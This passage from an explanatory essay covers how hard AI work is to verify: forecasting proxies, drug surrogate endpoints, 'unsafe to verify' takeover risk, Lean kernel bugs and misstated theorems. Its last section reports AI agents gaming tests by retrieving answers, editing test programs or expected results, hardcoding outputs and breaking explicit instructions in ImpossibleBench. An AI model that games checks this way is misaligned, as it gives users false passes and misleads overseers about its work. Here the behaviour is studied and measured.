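Developers can avoid the wait by using events that have already happened. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) showed a model only the news up to a certain date and asked it about the following days or weeks. A separate AI read later news to establish what had happened. They trained the model on 5,120 such questions and tested it on 293 others that people had written for Metaculus. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability it gave and the outcome (1 or 0), fell from 0.247 to 0.179. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the model was barely better than that before training.

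This works only for events after the model's training data ends, since the answer might otherwise be in that data. Practising ten-year forecasts this way would require a model trained on no data from the past ten years.

### Early proxies

When an outcome takes too long to observe, people often check an earlier measure that they expect to correlate with it. Since 1992, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration has offered accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious conditions. A company can sell such a drug on the evidence of a surrogate endpoint, an early measure such as a laboratory result or a shrinking tumour, but must run a further trial to confirm that patients benefit.

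Accelerated approval saves time, which matters because many patients with advanced cancer would die before the confirmatory trials were complete. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* examined 38 drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2017, and found that the FDA had allowed a median of 49 months to complete those trials.

The risk is that the proxy improves without the patient benefiting. A tumour counts as responding if it shrinks by 30%, but it may grow back, or the drug's side effects may cancel the gain. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* cites an earlier count in which 67% of cancer drug approvals between 2008 and 2012 relied on a proxy. After four and a half years on the market, 86% of those either had shown no improvement in survival or had an unknown effect on it. *Assessment of Coverage in England of Cancer Drugs*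 reports that later trials had shown longer survival for 19 of 87 uses of cancer drugs with accelerated approval.

The other 68 did not necessarily fail, since in many such cases nobody has found out. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* reports that nearly half of the uses that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial. For 61% of the 38 drugs in the Medicare study, the confirmatory trials measured only surrogates. Regulators had accepted surrogates as a temporary measure, but for many drugs they became the final check.

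Forecasters can also be scored without waiting for outcomes, by comparing each person's forecasts with the average forecast of a large group. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, an article by a participant in the project that first identified superforecasters, reports that building a real track record took about 100 questions and nine months. Scoring against the crowd is almost as good at finding skilled forecasters, but it penalises anyone who sees something the crowd has missed. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability to this happening so early, and domain experts had given 8.6%. Scoring against the crowd would have made someone who said 60% look like a poor forecaster for three years.

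A rubric that scores how a forecaster reached an answer can also act as a proxy. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined 150 attempts by AI systems to forecast 30 events in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*. Attempts with errors such as overstated evidence or faulty logic got the outcome right about as often as the others. The researchers conclude that outcomes cannot reveal bad reasoning, but with so few events, the result is equally consistent with these errors mattering little.

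Their training experiment is better evidence. An AI judge scored a model's searches, use of evidence and reasoning without seeing the outcome. Training on those scores improved the model's Brier score from 0.192 to 0.151 on 229 ForecastBench questions, and from 0.162 to 0.147 on a second set of 126. Because the events resolved within weeks, people could tell that the judge's scores were a useful proxy. A developer could use the same rubric for forecasts about the 2040s but could not test it this way.

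In public policy the delays are longer and there are fewer cases to learn from. In the 1990s the American government's Moving to Opportunity experiment offered randomly chosen families in public housing a voucher to move to a less poor neighbourhood. Early evaluations found no effect on adults' earnings. In 2015 the economists Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz reported that children whose families had used the voucher before they turned 13 earned about 31% more in their mid-twenties than similar children in the comparison group. Anyone who judged the policy on earnings after five years would have undervalued it. Researchers could correct the mistake only because the government had chosen the families at random. Most policies apply to everyone at once, so even after twenty years people can disagree about what caused the result.

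The 2022 tournament, with 169 experts and superforecasters, tested whether a good record on short-run questions shows whom to believe about long-run ones. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have resolved, and the next group will resolve in 2030. People's accuracy on the short-run questions has so far had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risks to humanity, so the accurate forecasters do not share a view of those risks that others could adopt.

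### When the decisive test is the disaster

Waiting for the outcome doesn't help when people need to prevent that outcome. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, Griffin calls such tasks "unsafe to verify". Griffin argues that there is often a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients provides direct feedback, but a patient may die if the drug fails. Testing it in a petri dish avoids that risk, but the result may not carry over to people.

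Griffin thinks this trade-off is easier to manage for making AI more capable than for making it safe. A developer who wants an AI that makes money can train it first on a pretend trading account, then on a real one, and finally on the value of a whole company. Each step is more direct than the last, the risk rises gradually, and a failure costs money that the developer can afford to lose. This training can also help with vague tasks such as writing a document on company culture, which is hard to grade but has effects that eventually appear in profits.

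A developer who wants to know whether a superintelligent AI would turn on people has no comparable series of steps, because testing this directly would mean risking the catastrophe. The developer has to rely on the indirect evidence that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Griffin warns in particular against training AI to produce research that merely looks good to human evaluators. Capabilities research could therefore speed up while safety research falls behind, even if the safety problem can be solved.

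This difficulty is separate from fuzziness, although Griffin suggests it may be part of what makes some tasks fuzzy. The criterion for an AI takeover is clear, because everyone would recognise one if it happened, but nobody can safely apply that criterion.

Engineers certify some things without running the decisive test. To judge whether a reactor's containment building would hold in a meltdown, they test components and use physical theory to predict how the results scale up, rather than melting down a working reactor. Griffin's argument therefore depends on whether anything similar exists for AI. Two questions are still open, according to the note: how much experiments on today's models reveal about superhuman ones, and how smoothly one generation of models leads to the next. One reader replied that progress so far has been rapid but continuous, with smaller gaps between models as releases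 become more frequent. Smaller gaps make each extrapolation shorter, but there is still a point at which a model first becomes able to do irreversible harm, and before then nobody has seen how a model with that ability behaves.

Another reader asked who has to be convinced. Before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and army officers had to take the physicists' word for the answer. Heads of government and of AI companies could be in the same position.

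### Moving a task up the scale

People can often make work easier to check by preparing in advance. Wei points out that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and that a good set of test cases does the same for many programming problems.

Suppose the hospital from the previous section at first asks an AI only for "a good rota". The head nurse has to judge each proposal from experience, and she finds out how well she judged a year later, when she sees who has resigned. To save time, she lists the complaints staff made about earlier rotas, and a program checks each new rota against the list. Later she and a programmer turn everything she can state exactly into formal rules, such as that nobody works more than five nights in a row and that every shift includes someone who can run the ward alone. A computer can now check a rota in a moment, so the AI can try thousands.

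But a rota can pass every rule the computer checks and still not be the good rota the hospital wanted. If no rule covers weekends, the computer will accept a rota that gives every weekend to the three newest nurses. She can add a rule about weekends, but she can't list in advance everything she would object to on sight. The rules also reject some rotas she would have allowed, such as one where a nurse volunteers for a sixth night in exchange for a free weekend.

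*Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test tasks for AI, gives a rough test of whether a task description is complete. Two experts who read it should write checkers that accept the same work. Two head nurses asked for "a good rota" would write different checkers, but their checkers would agree if they were given the rules, which describe a narrower task. The guide tells authors to reject tasks with subjective grading, such as making a game more fun. The Qwen team says that researchers who train AI agents similarly rewrite tasks to fit a checker, drop those that don't fit, or score only part of the work, so the tasks differ from the jobs people actually have. A high score on such tasks is therefore weaker evidence that an AI can do the original jobs.

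The head nurse can recover some of what she lost by reading a few of the accepted rotas each month and keeping track of who resigns. This uses some of the time the rules saved her, but she has no other way to find out which rules are missing.

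## Formal proofs: what the strongest check leaves open

A program that checks rotas against a hospital's rules can approve a bad rota because the program has a bug or because the rules leave out something the head nurse cares about. Formal proof is a much stronger check, but it can fail for the same two reasons, and both kinds of failure occurred in 2026.

### How Lean accepts a proof

Suppose someone wants Lean to confirm that 49 is the square of a whole number. This takes four steps.

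1. Someone writes the claim in Lean's language. This formal statement is the specification.
2. A person or an AI writes a proof, usually as a series of commands called tactics, such as "simplify this" or "try every case". Lean runs the commands and builds a proof term, which is a complete record of the argument. Here the term contains the number 7 and a justification that 7 × 7 = 49.
3. A program called the kernel checks that the term proves the statement, using only the fixed rules of Lean's logic. If the term contained 8 instead of 7, the kernel would reject it.
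4. The user asks Lean to list the axioms behind the proof, meaning the statements it takes for granted.

Nobody has to trust the tactics, or whoever chose them, because the kernel checks the finished term.

The fourth step is easy to skip. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, names three standard axioms, which are harmless. Roughly, they let mathematicians treat two statements as equal if each implies the other, pick an element from any nonempty collection, and merge things they have declared equivalent. Any other axiom on a proof's list needs an explanation. For example, an author can mark a gap with the word "sorry", and Lean will carry on as if the gap were filled. *Introduction to Lean* (Naskrecki) explains that "sorry" becomes part of the proof term, so the list of axioms reveals it. *ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) audited the published output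 of several AI provers and found that one system's "released proofs" for a well-known benchmark were just the problems with "sorry" in place of the proofs.

In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the security company Trail of Bits made Lean show blue ticks, the sign of a proved theorem, beside a bogus proof short enough to fit in a screenshot. Lean can speed up a calculation by running it as compiled code. For the same input, a function that cuts a piece out of a string of text gave an empty string according to Lean's logic but the whole string when compiled. Together, the two results prove that an empty string is not empty, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. Lean's kernel was working correctly. It had accepted the compiled result as an extra axiom, which was visible in the list of axioms the proof used.

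### The trusted base

The manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to fool the system or the user. It classes unreviewed AI-written proofs as malicious and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. The user writes the statement to be proved in a separate file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, and exports the proof term. Outside the sandbox, it then checks the term with one or more kernels and confirms that the proved theorem matches the statement in the user's file.

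According to The Lean Language Reference, the user still has to trust that:

- Lean's logic is consistent;
- comparator itself works correctly;
- nothing can escape from the sandbox;
- no bug or combination of bugs gets a false proof past every kernel used;
- the statement in the user's file means what the user thinks it means.

The first item on the list is the least worrying. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites a 1997 result that a close relative of Lean's logic translates into ordinary set theory with some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that set theory would be a problem for much of mathematics, not just for computer-checked proofs. The problems in 2026 came from the last two items.

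### Bugs in the kernel

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no "sorry", and it was accepted by both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent kernel.

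The disproof was false. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), written by Lean's creator, explains how it worked. Lean users can define new types of object, and these definitions can take parameters. In some nested definitions, the kernel dropped parameters that nothing else used, and so never checked them. A program could put nonsense in those parameters and use it to prove a contradiction. Lean's normal interface would have rejected the nonsense, but a program can bypass the interface and send definitions directly to the kernel.

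Nanoda did check that spot, but it had an unrelated bug, which its developer had fixed only a week before the report about Lean. Kumar's proof contained exactly the kind of nonsense that the old version of nanoda let through. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

The Lean developers released a repaired version on 28 July. Its release note, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), warns that the bug could also be exploited through comparator. That made it more serious than the bug they had fixed six days earlier, which did not affect comparator, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Patrick Hulin had found the earlier bug with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

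More followed in August. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes two bugs for which OpenAI's internal models produced exploits:

- To save time, the kernel remembered which expressions it had found equal and chained the results together. Its test for equality sometimes misses a true match, so the answer to one question could depend on which questions came before it. An OpenAI agent used this to prove a contradiction in two different ways. Nanoda rejected both.
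- The kernel could misjudge whether an expression was a proposition, and so skip a check that applies only to propositions. Nanoda accepted the resulting false proof too. The developers believe that a third kernel, lean4lean, does not have this bug.

The same release fixed a flaw in memory management that could produce a false proof on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. It also required a newer version of an outside library for large-number arithmetic, because older versions sometimes gave wrong answers. The memory manager and the library had both been part of the trusted base, although neither has anything to do with logic.

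Lean's defenders can fairly reply that the team pushed a fix for the Collatz bug an hour after receiving the report, added the exploit to a public set of tests for all kernels, and began tracking nanoda daily so that users would get its fixes promptly. Only code that sends unusual definitions directly to the kernel could reach the bug, and ordinary proofs don't need to do that. De Moura also points out that Kumar's proof needed two different bugs in two programs, so checking with an independent kernel still makes cheating harder.

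Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival system Isabelle, objected in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (30 July 2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI cybersecurity model had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This answers part of Paulson's objection, although the AI's search exposed the mistakes, rather than someone running nanoda on a proof. Paulson also complains that Lean's kernel does too much. Older designs put fewer rules in the kernel and derive the rest from them, which leaves less code to trust.

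The bugs also limit what a user can infer from agreement between kernels. Separately written programs are unlikely to share an accidental error, but someone searching for errors needs only one usable bug in each program and a way to combine them. The programs also aren't fully independent. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its author copied that part of the design from the official kernel. Adding kernels still helps, since each is one more program to defeat, but it doesn't reduce the chance of accepting a false result as predictably as adding rounds of Freivalds' check does.

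According to *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, anyone who read Kumar's proof could see that it relied on a trick, and Claude could too. The post proposes a bet that within a year a false proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI. This is more plausible for a proof with millions of lines, where a trick is easier to hide. Still, the kernel is a single program that many experts are trying to break, and each repair protects every later proof. Theorem statements are a bigger problem because each theorem has its own.

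### Proofs of the wrong statement

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem concerns sums of powers, and a plausible attempt at stating it in Lean is that, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3,

$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n$$

This is false, because in Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody could prove the statement with a sound kernel, and anyone who tried would soon look for the reason.

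A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero and 3 − 5 equals 0. Now take Goldbach's conjecture, a famous open problem which implies that every even number from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes. Suppose someone writes it as follows: for every even number n of at least 6, there are primes p and q such that

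$$(p + q) - n = 0$$

In ordinary arithmetic this means p + q = n. In Lean, p = 3 and q = 3 work for every n. If n is 20, for example, 6 − 20 equals 0. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated the conjecture with this kind of subtraction and submitted a proof to the public online version of comparator. All six kernel checks correctly accepted it, because the proof did establish the statement as written.

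Such mistakes also happen by accident. A 2026 audit, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five sets widely used to measure how well AI proves theorems in Lean. The checks raised 4,833 warnings. A computer could confirm the fault in 398 of them, for example by finding a counterexample or by showing that a theorem's assumptions could never all hold. If each confirmed fault is in a different problem, about 4% of the problems are faulty. The true share could be higher, since a computer often can't confirm a missing condition or a bad translation.

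Correcting the faults moved AI systems' scores in both directions. Truncated subtraction could raise a score by making the false version of Goldbach's conjecture easy. It could also lower a score by making it impossible to prove that (a − b) + b always equals a, since (3 − 5) + 5 is now 5.

Yang and colleagues measured the two kinds of failure separately. The kernel accepted all 635 proofs they took from two AI systems. Eleven relied on compiled code, which is how Trail of Bits "proved" Fermat's theorem. But an automatic comparison of the formal statements with the original wording flagged 15.2% of the problems in one set as mismatched. This method is rough because it measures only how similar two texts are, but the rate was close to one that human experts had found.

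Sometimes the formal statement is fine but is not the result that readers hear about. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but someone who heard that the paper "came with a Lean proof" could easily assume that the code proved the conjecture.

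Checking a statement takes seconds when it uses only familiar terms. The Mathlib library has more than 100,000 definitions that people have vetted. When a theorem needs concepts not yet in the library, its meaning depends on new definitions, which someone also has to read. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of new code.

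He also describes a proof by the company Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the theorem means, and he has not met anyone who claims to have checked them carefully. He says the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom managed to prove the theorem. The proof is good evidence against some errors but not others. If the code defined one of the groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. But if a definition were so loose that it admitted groups that didn't belong, the theorem would be easier to prove.

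### Navier–Stokes: the right statement

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, at which point the equations break down. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for an answer, published an official problem description in 2000 that lists four statements, any one of which would settle the problem if proved.

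| Statement | Space | Claim | External force |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unbounded | A smooth solution always exists | None |
| B | Repeating | A smooth solution always exists | None |
| C | Unbounded | Sometimes there is no smooth solution | Smooth force allowed |
| D | Repeating | Sometimes there is no smooth solution | Smooth force allowed |

Even with this text to work from, people found the problem hard to state in Lean. In March 2025, Morrison (2025) pointed out trouble with a version in a public collection of Lean statements. It stated that for a given problem, a smooth solution either exists or breaks down, which is close to saying that something either happens or doesn't. In January 2026, somebody claimed a proof based on the same collection. Tomas Skrivan said on the Lean community's forum that he thought the formal statement was wrong (Vergo and Skrivan, 2026). Among other things,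 he noted that it let a solution run only until a finite time T. The official problem requires a solution for all time, and mathematicians have long known that smooth solutions exist for a short time.

According to the collection's history in *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, its maintainers closed a different loophole in the Navier–Stokes statement in April. In June they removed an either-or version of the statement, which reappeared in July and had to be removed again in September.

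On 8 September OpenAI announced that it had solved the problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof roughly 88 hours after the effort began, and that GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version. The company proved statements C and D. In its example, a fluid starts at rest and an external force sets it moving. The force stays smooth and the fluid's energy stays finite, but the speed at the centre of a shrinking vortex grows without limit. The paper's accompanying Lean code, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, covers every positive viscosity (a fluid's resistance to flowing).

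The word "smooth" matters in this statement because Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already produced breakdowns in related equations using forces that were not smooth, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. A formal statement without that condition would have been much closer to their earlier work. The theorem is also limited to fluids acted on by an external force. Statements A and B assume no such force, so C and D don't contradict them, and an undisturbed fluid might still stay smooth forever. People can reasonably regard whether it does as the deeper question. OpenAI nevertheless proved one of the alternatives that the official description had set out 26 years earlier, and Charles Fefferman, who wrote that description, told Quanta he was thrilled that the problem was solved.

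Until recently, a formal proof on this scale would have been impractical. Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about stacking spheres, estimates that the project took about 20 years of human work. Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, uses an old rule of thumb that a page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours to formalise. He assumes that research is twenty times harder, which gives 132,800 hours for OpenAI's 166 pages. Comparing this with 17 hours overstates the saving, because the first figure is human working hours and the second is elapsed time on an unknown number of machines. But the saving is still very large, so developers can now ask for a formal proof routinely.

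The Lean proof certifies the theorem, but not the paper that explains it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show the difference with a small example. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that

$$x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \geq 0 \quad \text{for } x \geq -1$$

The wrong proof factorised the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct factorisation is (x + 1)(x − 1)². When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model wrote a correct proof instead, and Lean accepted it. Someone who saw only that Lean accepted the proof could conclude that the original argument was sound.

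Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. In one, the paper claims to control a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five. The paper's claim is stronger, so the code does not confirm it. They say the paper needs ordinary peer review, not that it is wrong. Such mismatches matter a great deal to a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper, but not to someone who just wants to know whether the theorem is true.

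### Yang–Mills: a statement that was too weak

Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used the quantum version for decades without a proof that it makes mathematical sense. In October OpenAI produced a proof that it does, along with a Lean version, and gave both to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians. *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) reports that the written version is 1,147 pages long.

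The committee concentrated on what the Lean code meant. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said on 3 November that they were checking whether the code's definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal and written versions agreed.

In its statement of 25 November, the committee said that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "initially a bit too weak". The theorem did not establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Checking the proof by computer could not have revealed this, because the proof was valid and the fault was in what it proved. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them.

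This is the best-documented case so far of an AI proving a misstated version of a major open problem. Once people had corrected the statement, the check worked well. The five experts had to know what would make a theory count as Yang–Mills theory and turn that knowledge into precise conditions. The computer did the rest, so they didn't need to go through 1,147 pages line by line to decide whether the theorem was true. Douglas and colleagues likewise say that a computer settles whether the proof is valid, and that the hard part is deciding whether the theorem proved is the one announced.

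They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier research the construction builds on. A kernel does not check for credit. It also does not check whether anyone understands the result, which is a separate complaint many mathematicians have.

Comparator would not have caught the weak statement. It protects a user who writes the statement independently and then compares the submitted proof with it, but here OpenAI had supplied both the proof and the statement. Catching the weakness therefore depended on five people who knew the subject well enough to write a better statement, and for some new subjects very few people may be able to do that.

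### Proofs about software

The same method works for programs. Instead of running a program on a few hundred examples, a programmer can state what it should do and prove that it does so for every possible input. Take a program that compresses files. A natural specification is that, for every file x,

$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(x)) = x$$

A proof can cover every file, which no set of tests could do, but the specification is still too weak. A program that returns every file unchanged satisfies it without compressing anything. The specification also covers only files that the compressor has produced, so it leaves open what the decompressor does with a damaged or malicious file sent by an attacker.

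In 2026 a researcher tested lean-zip, a compression library with proofs in Lean, by feeding it many malformed inputs. He or she found no errors in the code that the proofs covered, but found two bugs outside it. One was in the unverified code that reads archive files, where a malicious file could use up all the computer's memory. The other was in the runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. It allowed data to overflow the space set aside for it, and attackers often use such overflows to take control of a machine.

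Some programmers thought it unfair to call these bugs in a verified program, since every theorem was still true. Others replied that people run the whole program, not just the verified part. The second group is right when the question is whether to rely on the software, because a crash does the same damage whether or not the code that caused it was verified. Developers can extend the proofs to cover more of the software. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system core, extended theirs to the compiled program, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. But each extension needs another specification, and someone has to notice that it is missing.

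An untrusted author makes this harder. Someone who asks a trusted colleague for a sorting program needs to specify only that it sorts, because the colleague won't add code that copies passwords. If the author might do that, the specification has to rule it out, along with everything else the program shouldn't do.

The problem is more manageable when proofs take little effort to produce. A reader of Cook's post observed that people can then revise the specification repeatedly. A customer who discovers a missing condition can add it and have an AI prove the new version. Proving a narrower property also helps. Nobody can fully specify a good payment system, but Cook gives the example of proving that a smart contract, a program that moves money automatically, never creates a liability above a certain limit. That condition fits in one line, and a customer can understand it without reading the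 program. A contract could respect the limit and still pay the wrong person, so the customer would need another theorem to rule that out.

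## How AI systems pass tests and graders without doing the task

Few programs come with a proof that they are correct, so someone who asks an AI to fix a bug usually accepts the repaired program if it passes a set of tests. But an AI can pass tests without doing what the user wanted, and training it to pass tests can make it better at doing so.

### Honest mistakes, looked-up answers and interference

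Suppose a shop wants a function that calculates the price of an order, with 10% off orders over £100. As tests, it supplies ten sample orders with the right prices. A bad function can pass in three ways:

- The AI makes an honest mistake that the tests miss. It also gives the discount on orders of exactly £100, and none of the sample orders comes to exactly £100.
- The AI looks up the answers. It finds the file of expected prices and writes a function that returns those ten prices for those ten orders.
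- The AI interferes with the test. It edits the program that compares the prices, so that the program reports success whatever the function returns.

The shop sees ten passes each time. Looking up answers and interfering with the test are both reward hacking, but an honest mistake is not, because the AI was trying to do the task.

Some programs partly solve the task and partly guess what the tests contain. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes a program by Anthropic's coding agent that solved small cases properly and printed 0 for every large one. In a code comment, the agent wrote that the answer to most of the large test cases was probably 0.

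A looked-up answer can also be right. If an AI copies the original developers' fix for a bug, the user gets working software. The result is a false pass only for someone who wanted to know whether the AI could fix a bug that nobody had fixed before. NIST, the American standards agency, defines cheating on an evaluation as producing a solution that violates what the evaluator intended, whether or not the model broke a stated rule or should have known better.

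Honest mistakes can pass because tests don't check everything. Many of the measurements come from SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks built from already-fixed bugs in public software. The AI gets a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and tests decide whether its repair works. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, took 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a version vetted by human developers, and had Claude Sonnet 4 write repairs that were wrong but might pass. It wrote wrong repairs that passed the tests on 14 of the tasks, at a cost of about $6.

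Those errors were deliberate, so the result shows how many of the test suites have a gap, not how often honest work passes because of one. Rajan cites another project, SWE-ABS, that comes closer to measuring this. It strengthened the tests and then rejected 19.71% of the AI-written repairs that had passed the original ones. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, applied a stricter standard in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It found that the software's maintainers would reject about half of the passing repairs by AI agents from 2024 and 2025. Maintainers also reject working code, for example because it is hard to read, so not all of these repairs are false passes.

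### What a pass is worth

Three numbers determine how likely it is that passed work is correct. Let p be the share of attempts that are correct, s the chance that a correct attempt passes, and f the chance that a wrong attempt passes. Then ps of all attempts are correct and pass, and (1 − p)f are wrong and pass. The chance that a passed attempt is correct is therefore

$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

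The table shows what happens to 1,000 attempts when correct work passes 95% of the time.

| Share correct (p) | Chance that wrong work passes (f) | Correct and passed | Wrong and passed | Chance that passed work is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 570 | 20 | 97% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 570 | 120 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 95 | 270 | 26% |

The last row differs from the one above it only in that the AI is worse at the task. The tests are equally good, but about three quarters of the work that passes is wrong. A user who has learned to trust passed work on easy tasks can be badly misled on hard ones.

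Weak checkers like these exist. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on errands on a simulated phone, such as rearranging a calendar or ordering a cab. People labelled 450 attempts by hand, and an AI judge then decided which had succeeded. The judge passed 83% of the correct attempts, but only 53% of the attempts it passed were correct. Together with its 72% agreement with the human labels, these figures imply that about 31% of the attempts were correct and that the judge passed about a third of the wrong ones. Another checker compared each action that changed something on the phone with a reference list, and used an AI only to judge flexible details such as the wording of messages. Of the attempts it passed, 99% were correct.

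Repeated attempts make this worse. If a task is impossible, p is 0 and every pass is false. With f = 0.05, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$$

Real attempts at the same task are not independent, because each one faces the same gaps in the tests. Suppose the 5% average came entirely from one impossible task in ten, whose tests accept half of all wrong attempts. Making 50 attempts at every task would then produce a false pass on only about 10% of them, but a false pass on those tasks would be almost certain.

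### Why training makes false passes more common

The chance that wrong work passes depends on both the model and the tests, and training changes the model. DeepSeek's training method rewards wrong work that passes as much as correct work, so it reinforces both.

Suppose a problem is too hard for the model, and only one of its sixteen attempts passes, by a trick. The mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the trick has an advantage of about +3.87 and each failure about −0.26. In the earlier example, where four of the sixteen attempts were right, each correct attempt had an advantage of only +1.73. Training therefore reinforces the trick more than twice as strongly as each of those correct attempts.

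A lone genuine success also gets +3.87, which is how a model learns to solve hard problems. But the harder the problem, the more likely a lone pass is false.

Training also makes more attempts correct, so the share of passes that are false can rise or fall. It rose in the Qwen team's experiments. *The Verification Horizon* describes a training run in which the pass rate stayed high while the share of attempts that passed without a suspicious shortcut fell sharply near the end. The resulting model passed about 78% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and an automatic monitor flagged a shortcut in just over half of those passes.

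Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, compared two DeepSeek models with the same design and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, which then learned mostly by imitating examples, took shortcuts in 0.6% of runs, compared with 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which then learned by reinforcement learning. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap. But at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google too, the models that relied more on reinforcement learning for reasoning took more shortcuts.

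The Qwen team also had an AI review one model's attempts at its training tasks, and recorded how often attempts with each kind of suspicious behaviour passed. Overall, 60% of the attempts passed.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Share of those that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving the published solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking for a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
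| Writing the repair with the grader in mind | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tailoring code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Changing the expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Changing the program that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |

Looking for an existing solution was the only behaviour with an above-average pass rate. The team had already removed later versions of the code from the projects' histories and cut off internet access where a task did not need it. It interprets the low pass rates for the other behaviours as a sign that such measures made those behaviours less effective. But the table would show the same pattern if the model mostly tampered with tests when it was stuck, because those attempts would usually have failed anyway. Tampering might still have rescued some of them.

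### Tasks with no honest solution

A false pass is often hard to tell from a real success. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this problem by altering the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the descriptions. For example, the description might specify a function that recognises prime numbers while a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. The researchers instructed the model to stop and report any faulty test instead of shaping its code to pass, so any pass was a false one.

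GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one test was wrong, so a correct solution would fail. In another version, the tests contradicted each other, for instance by requiring a function to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. GPT-5 passed 54% of these tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%. Some models edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others found ways to satisfy both tests. GPT-5 once created an object that the computer treated as equal to any text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a function that counted its calls and changed its answer on the second one.

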